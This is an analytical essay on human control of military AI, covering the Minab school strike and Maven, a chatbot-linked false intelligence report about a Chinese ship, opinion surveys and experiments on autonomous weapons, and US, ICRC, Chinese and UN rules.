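On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026). Human Rights Watch notes that Iranian authorities put the number at 175 or more, and Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

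The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, playground markings and a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military. According to Newser, people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the target list labelled the building a factory.

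The Pentagon's investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. Members of Congress called for the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had still not released it when Torpey wrote on 20 September, and a spokesperson said the incident remained under investigation. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike and later said nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

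### Old data, ignored warnings and trust in Maven

The first detailed accounts blamed people. In March, former military officials told Albergotti that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Bloomberg later found that one analyst had noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The note never reached the people who planned the strike.

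In July, three sources gave CNN a more damaging account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. If these sources are right, the people preparing the strikes had reason to doubt their information because of its age, even if they had never heard of the school.

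In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven. As Torpey summarises their account, planners entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old records or contradictions, for reasons that are unclear. In the experiments on automation bias, people accepted a machine's wrong advice, whereas at Minab some people apparently took the absence of a warning as reassurance, although the software was not designed to give such warnings.

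The same officials said human review was under heavy pressure. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and the pace of that attack left less time for further confirmation. The Defense Department's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had fallen from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

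These explanations mostly fit together. An old record put the school on the list, and haste and misplaced trust could explain why nobody took it off. The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are harder to reconcile on one point, because CNN describes software that warned users about old intelligence, while Bloomberg describes users who wrongly expected such a warning. The two accounts may be about different programs or different staff, and the unpublished report might show which.

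The UN mission did not need to settle that question, because the duty to verify a target applies to the attacker whether the error began with an analyst, a database or a program. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The mission considered this worse than negligence because it believed the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial.

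### Palantir's reply and the new software

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. That may describe the contracts correctly, and it leaves more responsibility with the people who approved the strike. Anyone who saw the warnings and dismissed them had a real chance to prevent the deaths, so Minab does not look like a responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, even if secrecy makes it hard to identify them.

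After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, the functions have already caught some anomalies. This is good evidence that software can help, and it suggests that the Minab record was not the only faulty one.

The benefit depends on whether people keep checking. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 targets are based on outdated records, and reviewers working without the new functions catch 25 of them. If the new functions catch 40 and reviewers find half of the remaining ten, only five get through. If reviewers stop checking and rely on the new functions instead, ten get through, which is still fewer than the 25 missed without them. But if the new functions catch only 20 and reviewers stop checking, 30 get through, five more than without them.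 An army would need to measure how many errors the new functions miss before letting anyone rely on them.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

AI can also influence a decision to use force even when no targeting system is involved. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that an analyst had used AI and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts related to nuclear weapons. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest.

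Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war".

People made the decisions throughout. Whoever prepared to order the boarding relied on an intelligence report, perhaps without knowing a chatbot had contributed to it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

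Someone caught the error in time, but CNN's account leaves unclear how. The incident is a success for human review, though a very late one, if a second analyst read the manifest, but not if the truth came out by chance. Either way, the delay did no significant harm, because there were no weapons parts to seize. An army could make such errors easier to catch by requiring analysts to mark which claims came from AI and attach the original document. With that rule in place, the commander's staff could have read the manifest before any aircraft took off.

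### Slower review or better software

Some observers conclude from these cases that human control failed because armies put speed first. Others see ordinary mistakes by people using bad records, and think better software would reduce them. Such mistakes also happen without AI, as in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

If the planners in 2026 had worked at the same pace with an accurate database, the school would not have been on the list. Spending twice as long reading the faulty database would probably not have prevented the attack, since, as Albergotti points out, reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt the record. More time helps only if people use it to look for new information. Connecting the databases would have brought the analyst's note to the planners while barely slowing their work. The Decoder also describes proposals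 to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps.

CNN's sources give the main reason not to blame the data alone. If officials ignored warnings to check old intelligence because checking took time, they might have ignored better warnings too, and the children might still have died. On the available evidence, bad data explains why the school became a target, but haste better explains why officials didn't correct the mistake.

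The check would not have taken much staff time. At half an hour per target, reviewing recent images of 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. The single specialist left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed about twelve weeks. Planners could also have struck missile launchers and air defences first and left doubtful buildings for later. Delay has a military disadvantage, since an enemy can move people and equipment out of a building once a war begins, but it is hard to see how that could have outweighed the lives at stake in Minab. The Revolutionary Guards' navy used other buildings on the same block, but no evidence has emerged that it was still using the school.

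If +972's sources are right, Gaza fits the speed explanation more closely. A better program would have wrongly marked fewer people, but the officers said the army knew the error rate and chose not to require a thorough check. Commanders with better software could make the same choice and use the extra accuracy to justify a longer list, which may increase the total number of mistakes.

None of these cases shows that people should have had less control. An autonomous weapon that relied on the same database would have attacked the same school. In Gaza, removing a 20-second check would have saved about 206 hours of work across the whole list. Davidovic's argument for removing people applies where their involvement makes results worse, and nobody has produced evidence that it did in these cases.

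### What anonymous officials can establish

When several people with first-hand knowledge independently describe the same event, it probably happened. In Minab, satellite images also confirm much of what officials said about the site. Anonymous accounts are weaker evidence of how common a practice was. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of their own habits early in the war. Other officers may have taken longer, and the army may have changed its practice since.

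Officials who discuss a failure may also want to shift the blame, and might point to Maven if they ignored a warning or to the intelligence agencies if they championed Maven. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, so the company has friends as well as critics inside the system. The explanation has already changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but in September others said that over-reliance on it had contributed. The later sources were closer to the investigation, so their account deserves more weight, but readers cannot check it against the investigators' evidence.

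Reporters also hear much more about failed reviews than successful ones. If a reviewer notices a school on a target list and removes it, nobody dies and there is little to investigate. The Chinese ship is an exception because aircraft had already taken off. Suppose reviewers remove 60 civilian sites from a list of 1,000 and miss one. The public learns only about the site they missed, and may conclude that review is worthless. It would see the same thing if the list had contained only that one civilian site and reviewers had removed nothing.

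Software that sends each plan to a commander could record every refusal, the reason for it and how long the review took. An army could publish the totals without identifying any target. It would also have to follow up a sample of the refusals, because some of the sites that reviewers removed from the plans would have been schools and others would have been launchers that later fired.

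## What the public and soldiers judge acceptable

Armies publish little about how they review targets, so most people judge military AI from news reports and general impressions. In surveys, respondents accept many military uses of AI but are least comfortable with machines that kill without human involvement. Experiments suggest that much of this discomfort depends on how often people expect the machine to hit the wrong target.

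### Six uses of AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, so most people probably answered before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The nine-country averages below give each country equal weight.

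| Use of AI | Nine countries | UK | US | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
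| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

The autonomous lethal system had the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. People seem to care about human control mainly when the machine can kill. Among the lethal uses, moving from a machine that suggests attacks to one that carries them out lowered the average by about 0.4 points, while moving from recommending routes to controlling drones, both non-lethal uses, lowered it by less than 0.1.

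The averages probably overstate support for autonomous weapons. The survey described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect people to object more to one designed for attack. People who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were also more likely to leave all six uses unrated, usually by answering "cannot assess". In France, 28.5% of respondents gave that answer to all six.

Respondents also agreed strongly, at 6.0 out of 7 on average, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Taken literally, that principle rules out the autonomous system, yet they rated it 4.5. Some may have imagined a person supervising the system, and some people agree with almost any survey statement. Agreement with an absolute principle doesn't reliably predict how people will judge a particular weapon.

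Views of AI in general predicted the ratings much better than principled opposition did. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on seeing AI as beneficial for society rated the autonomous lethal system 0.74 points higher. People who scored one standard deviation higher on principled opposition rated it only 0.17 points lower. These are correlations, so they don't show that a more favourable view of AI makes people more willing to accept autonomous weapons.

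An earlier Ipsos poll found more opposition. In December 2020, 62% of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 21% supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). Campaigners for a ban commissioned that poll. It covered different countries and asked a different question, so the two surveys can't show whether opposition has fallen. Neither survey told people whether the machine would perform better than a human, which they would need to know to decide what they would give up for human control.

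### Changing one fact at a time

A survey experiment can measure how much one fact affects approval. Suppose 500 people read that a drone hits the wrong person in 4% of strikes, and another 500 read the same story with a figure of 8%. If people are assigned a version at random, the two groups will be similar on average in age, politics and everything else. Any difference in approval too large to be luck must come from the error rate.

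In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) defends his experiment on Americans' support for these weapons. He built on a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which only 26% supported autonomous weapons, mostly to protect troops. Support in Horowitz's experiment was significantly higher among participants who read that the weapons would protect American soldiers or work better than the alternatives. Among those who read neither claim, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure.

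It is less clear that opposition fell. Carpenter (2016), in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, notes that about half of Horowitz's participants remained opposed even when they read favourable claims. If that figure is comparable with the 48%, the extra support came from people who had been unsure rather than from opponents.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how accuracy affects public support for autonomous weapons in *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023). In June 2022, they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one that selects the target autonomously. The researchers gave groups of respondents different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

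The researchers report the results as odds, meaning the number of people who preferred the autonomous drone divided by the number who preferred the piloted one. The last three percentages in the table are estimates calculated from the 7% and the changes in odds.

| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Change in odds from the row above | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No information | | 7% |
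| Equal for both drones | 2 times | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10 times | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times (not significant) | about 66% |

When the autonomous drone was no more accurate than the piloted one, nearly all participants preferred the piloted one. A modest advantage in accuracy was enough for a majority to choose the autonomous drone, and a larger advantage made little further difference. Most participants therefore did not treat human control as an absolute requirement. About a third still chose the piloted drone, perhaps because they objected to the autonomous one on principle or did not believe the accuracy figures.

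The low support in the first group partly reflects people's assumptions about machines. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who received no information about risk estimated the chance of misidentification at an average of about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But even people who thought the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the piloted drone, so fear of mistakes does not explain all of the resistance.

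Rosendorf and colleagues found less support for two common objections to autonomous weapons, which concern accountability and human dignity. Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not significantly raise the group's support for the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose it. When asked about human dignity, 71% saw no difference between the two drones, although 41% thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing.

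Participants had to choose one of the drones. They couldn't call off the strike, wait for better intelligence or have a person check the machine's choice, though real commanders often can. The experiment therefore shows what people prefer when more civilians are certain to die under human control, but not how often they think armies face that choice.

The three researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, though overall support was higher in China. Accuracy therefore matters to people outside the United States too. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

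### What senior officers trust

In Carpenter's 2013 survey, military personnel opposed autonomous weapons more than the general public did, and active-duty troops opposed them most of all. Yet soldiers have more to gain from these weapons than most civilians, since the weapons might save their lives. Opinion may have changed since the war in Ukraine made small attack drones familiar.

More recent evidence comes from a survey experiment that Lushenko ran in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied nine features randomly and independently, including precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one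 separately.

Full autonomy lowered officers' trust by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with control shared between people and the machine. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest. The highest number of civilian deaths had a far larger effect, lowering trust by 0.31 compared with two deaths or fewer. Autonomy lowered trust more when the technology carried out strikes. But officers also trusted AI operated entirely by hand less than AI with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust.

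International regulation raised officers' trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation, a difference that could easily be chance, though Lushenko emphasises international oversight. The officers seem to have wanted some outside check and cared little who provided it. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is surprising if officers feel pressure to match their rivals. Lushenko also cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors.

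Trust differs from moral approval, however. Lushenko defines trust as a willingness to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer could expect a weapon to work perfectly and still think it wrong to use. The reverse also happens. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) describes officers approving technologies "that they don't trust". One officer in the 2023 experiment wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it would be a big part of the future. Armies therefore can't assume that an officer who approves a weapon thinks it is safe.

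Some of the officers' comments do express moral judgments. One officer was willing to accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. That treats a soldier's life as equal to a civilian's, whereas Walzer thinks soldiers should accept extra risk to spare civilians.

### The public conscience clause

Public opinion may have some legal weight through the Martens clause, which appears in the Hague Convention and in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. When no treaty covers a weapon or method of war, the clause still protects people under the "dictates of public conscience", among other principles. Human Rights Watch relied on it in 2012 when calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, but lawyers disagree about what the clause requires.

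Horowitz concluded from his experiment that it was too early to say these weapons violated the clause, because favourable information could still change people's minds. Many people know little about the subject, and he thinks some of their answers may not reflect real opinions. In his view, anyone who claims to speak for humanity should have strong evidence.

Carpenter replied that Horowitz had measured how far people would depart from their conscience for practical benefits, which a conscience is supposed to resist. She noted that many Americans kept opposing torture even when a survey told them to assume it would work. When she asked people in 2013 to explain their views on autonomous weapons in their own words, supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. She also objected that Horowitz had tested possible advantages of the weapons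 but none of the dangers, such as civilian deaths.

But wanting to protect soldiers is a moral reason too, at least if their commanders owe them care. The later experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues also partly answers Carpenter's objection, because it varied the danger to civilians, and people who change their minds to spare civilians are still acting on conscience. On this evidence, weapons that make more mistakes than people do violate the public conscience, but it is not clear that autonomous weapons that make fewer do.

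Rosendorf and colleagues warn that a ban on autonomous weapons could lose public support if it is justified mainly by the machines' mistakes and the machines then improve. They advise campaigners to make the moral case as well. A government that wants the weapons could also win support by exaggerating their accuracy, because most people have no way to check.

### Whether intuitions are moral evidence

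Majorities in many societies once approved of slavery, so survey results can't settle whether it is permissible to keep human control when more people die as a result. The results might still count as evidence, because philosophers test principles against judgments about particular cases. If a philosopher calls a conclusion obviously unacceptable and most people accept it calmly, the philosopher has reason to reconsider. Large samples also include people with different training and interests from those who write about the ethics of war.

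Surveys matter most for moral arguments that depend on what people think, such as Sparrow's claim that killing by robot expresses contempt, which rests partly on custom. The finding that 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones is evidence against that claim, at least among Americans. Surveys matter less for Asaro's argument that people have a right to have a human decide whether to kill them, because a right can exist even if most people have never thought of it.

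Intuitions are weaker evidence when they rest on factual mistakes. Someone who prefers a pilot only because they overestimate the machine's errors has made no moral judgment in favour of human control. The experiments show which preferences remain once people have the same information. About 87% still chose the pilot when the risks were equal, which is some evidence that human control has value beyond preventing mistakes. But most people gave up human control when it meant a modestly higher risk to civilians, so for them that value seems small compared with innocent lives.

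The surveys provide much less evidence on whether human control is enough. Respondents in the nine countries mostly accepted AI that identifies targets for air strikes, without being told how carefully anyone would check those targets. They might have answered differently if they had read that an officer would spend 20 seconds on each name, as one Israeli officer described. No experiment described here varied the quality of the review while keeping a person in charge.

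The samples also leave out many of the people with the most at stake. The nine-country survey did not include Ukraine, Israel, Iran or Gaza, and nobody in the imagined Nigerian village had a say in which drone the commander should use. Villagers might care only about which drone was less likely to kill them, or they might insist on a pilot who could see their children and turn back.

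## What laws, military directives and contracts require

Civilians near a target have no say in which weapon a commander uses, but the law of war protects them regardless of what the public thinks of that weapon. Governments and companies have added their own rules, which are evidence of how much capability they will give up to keep people in control. However, a rule alone doesn't show that a state gave up any capability, because the rule may forbid an attack the state never wanted to make.

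### What attackers already owe

The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Most states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts the basic duties as customary law. The rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. They must verify targets, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

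These rules do not expressly require a person to approve each strike, and their effect depends largely on what counts as one attack. A commander who orders a crew to fire fifty shells at a trench has planned a single attack. A commander who releases a weapon against a tank column in an empty valley for ten minutes has arguably done the same, even if the weapon strikes six times. The argument fails for a weapon that searches a province for a week, because nobody can judge at launch whether the harm to people near a tank days later will be excessive. Existing law therefore seems to require limits set before launch, but it does not specify how tight they must be.

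The law also takes account of the capability that human control gives up. Feasibility depends on the military situation, so a ship's crew with five seconds to react has to check less than planners with a week. The duty to choose less harmful weapons can even count against a human check, as it would in the launcher case, where the machine would kill fewer civilians. Lawyers who think the law requires a human decision each time need a further argument, for instance that only a person can judge whether harm to civilians is excessive.

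### Liability for what nobody foresaw

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a bus, and prosecutors want to charge the commander who released it. To convict the commander of committing the crime directly, they normally have to prove intent or knowledge. Recklessness may be enough for some war crimes, but lawyers disagree about which. Prosecutors could instead rely on command responsibility, under which commanders are liable for crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But that doctrine assumes a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do.

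Critics conclude that commanders would escape punishment whenever a weapon did something unforeseeable. Human Rights Watch warned of such accountability gaps in 2025, according to Jurist. One reply is that the law already treats ordinary weapons this way. A crew commits no crime if its well-tested missile veers into a house because of a hidden fault.

Both sides can give too much weight to the word "unforeseeable". Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong kind of vehicle once in every 50 releases, for reasons its engineers cannot explain. The commander cannot foresee which vehicle it will hit but can expect about two releases in 100 to go wrong, so releasing it beside a busy road may be reckless. It is hardest to hold the commander responsible when the crime requires intent, or when the tests gave no hint of the fault.

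Under the protocol, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation if they break the rules, even if no guilty individual is found. Compensation could help the families of the dead, but it would not give them the responsible person Sparrow thinks they are entitled to.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new rules to add to existing law. Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow others if their targets, area, duration and number of attacks are limited and people can supervise them and step in. In a 2026 working paper, it asked states to confine these weapons to targets that are military by nature. Jurist reported that in November the ICRC again called for binding rules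 that preserve "meaningful human control".

Many targets in a war like Ukraine's are soldiers on foot or civilian vehicles that troops have taken over, and these rules would bar autonomous weapons from attacking either. People could still choose to attack both, including with drones whose pilots choose the target, so an army would lose only the attacks for which nobody could choose a target in time or get a signal through.

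### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials must verify that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment and that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from an operator.

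Several kinds of weapon need no senior approval, including the supervised defences of ships and bases. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals in cases of "urgent military need". The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires notice of such waivers, which makes them harder to hide but doesn't restrict them.

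Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office when the 2023 version of the directive came out, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not require a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports finding that phrase nowhere in Pentagon policy when the 2012 version was in force. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

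The directive's definition of failure shows most clearly how the Pentagon weighs control against capability. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive distinguishes this from eliminating risk by never attacking. The standard resembles the tolerance level that Simpson and Müller propose, but lacks their condition that the risk to civilians be as low as technology allows. The directive gives no number, so the officials who approve a weapon decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

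Senior officials don't review every weapon that can find its own targets. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and needs no senior approval, if its makers intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. Two identical missiles could therefore be classified differently if the army plans to use them differently. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

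Decision-support systems are a larger omission. The directive covers software that points out targets to a weapon's operator, but it doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, which may include a program that builds target lists for a whole headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring programs like Maven under the directive's testing rules. People at Central Command wrongly believed the software would flag old records, and such testing might have exposed the mistake.

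### Pressure for speed in Washington

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed an order to accelerate military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to its policy.

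The order still requires systems to be controllable and keeps commanders accountable. It defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. But people can monitor outcomes and correct a system after it has killed someone, so this definition doesn't require anyone to approve an attack or be able to stop it. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the order and considers an update sensible, depending on what it contains.

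Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried about the deadline. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent weapons from attacking American troops by mistake. He warned that enemies might trick hastily fielded systems into such attacks, which could lead other countries to close their bases or airspace to US forces. Patriot's record in 2003 makes his concern reasonable and shows that a human check can protect military capability as well as civilians.

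A Senate committee has proposed rules that would make "appropriate" judgment more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee finished its draft of the annual defence act on 10 June. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The rules will be binding only if the final act includes them.

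The loss of capability would depend on how lawyers read "intervention or termination". A drone could still work without a radio link if a timer that switches the weapon off counts as termination, but if an operator must be able to stop it at any moment, it would be unusable whenever the link was jammed. The requirement for records would reduce capability much less and would help investigators establish who was to blame, provided the data survived the explosion or reached a base beforehand.

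The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose proposed budget the department cut by two-thirds this year. A military that accepts a testing rule but doesn't pay for testers gives up little capability in exchange for control.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the armed services' scattered drone programmes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should reach initial operating capability by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Many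 uncrewed systems have a remote pilot, so the plan doesn't by itself reduce human control. But it will increase the number of machines each pilot or reviewer has to cover, unless the Pentagon also trains more people.

### The case for dropping the loop

American officials often reassure the public by promising a human in the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by that standard. The paper begins with the ambiguity that the AMRAAM missile illustrates, which is that a person's role depends on what the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just the car's speed and distance from the vehicle ahead.

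Even when everyone agrees on what the loop is, the test sets no standard for what the person in it must know or do. DiNapoli adds that the test draws attention away from people who influence an attack earlier, and encourages policymakers to put a person at the end of a process without asking what that person can contribute. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced was in the loop, and so were the people who approved the strike on Minab, although the decisive mistake was in a database.

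DiNapoli would replace the test with meaningful human control over how the military develops, selects and attacks targets, with different safeguards at each stage. He believes the Pentagon already applies such a standard in a disjointed form. If he is right, adopting it openly would barely reduce what existing weapons can do, though it could slow targeting software, where he sees a gap in regulation.

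Requiring a human in the loop has the advantage that an inspector can easily check whether somebody approved a strike. Deciding whether that person's control was meaningful takes much more evidence, and a commander in a hurry could call almost any control meaningful. Armies could keep an approval rule as a minimum for certain attacks and use DiNapoli's broader standard to judge whether the approval was meaningful.

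### Britain, NATO and China

Other governments use similarly flexible wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British military policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and wider defence doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Such wording lets a government accept more human control where that sacrifices little military capability and less where it sacrifices a lot.

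China supports a ban in principle but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it called an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, worked without human control throughout its task, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and could learn to exceed what people expected of it. A weapon apparently needs all five features to be banned. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and adding an off switch would exempt it.

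Applying four sets of rules to the same three weapons shows how far apart they are.

| Rules | Ship's gun that fires at missiles | Anti-tank weapon that searches an area | Drone that searches for soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law of war | Legal | Legal if its users can foresee and limit the harm | Legal only if it can also spare civilians, the wounded and people surrendering |
| US directive | Allowed without senior approval | Needs senior approval | Needs senior approval |
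| ICRC proposal | Allowed with supervision | Allowed within strict limits | Banned |
| China's 2022 proposal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if someone can stop it |

All four allow the ship's gun, for which requiring human approval of each shot would give up the most capability and protect the fewest people. They differ most over the drone that hunts soldiers.

### The UN text and the November conference

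The text that the UN experts adopted in September 2026 describes possible elements of an international agreement but is not binding. Its disputed phrase about control and judgment is vague enough that states can accept it while interpreting it differently. States then had to decide at the November review conference whether to turn such elements into a treaty.

Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Most governments at the conference thought the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets.

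The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few objections were enough to stop them. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, which comes close to saying openly that human control would weaken defence too much.

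The conference instead gave the experts a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate was diluted and delays a ban on weapons that target people. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also described the agreement as watered down.

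Support from 98 states is only limited evidence that states would give up capability, because many of them have no autonomous weapons to lose. Of the seven leading states, only Belgium belongs to NATO. The opposition of the United States and Russia is more informative, because both are building the weapons that a treaty would restrict. Supporters could negotiate a treaty in a forum that doesn't require consensus, as states did with landmines, but they could not make the major military powers join.

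### Anthropic and the Pentagon

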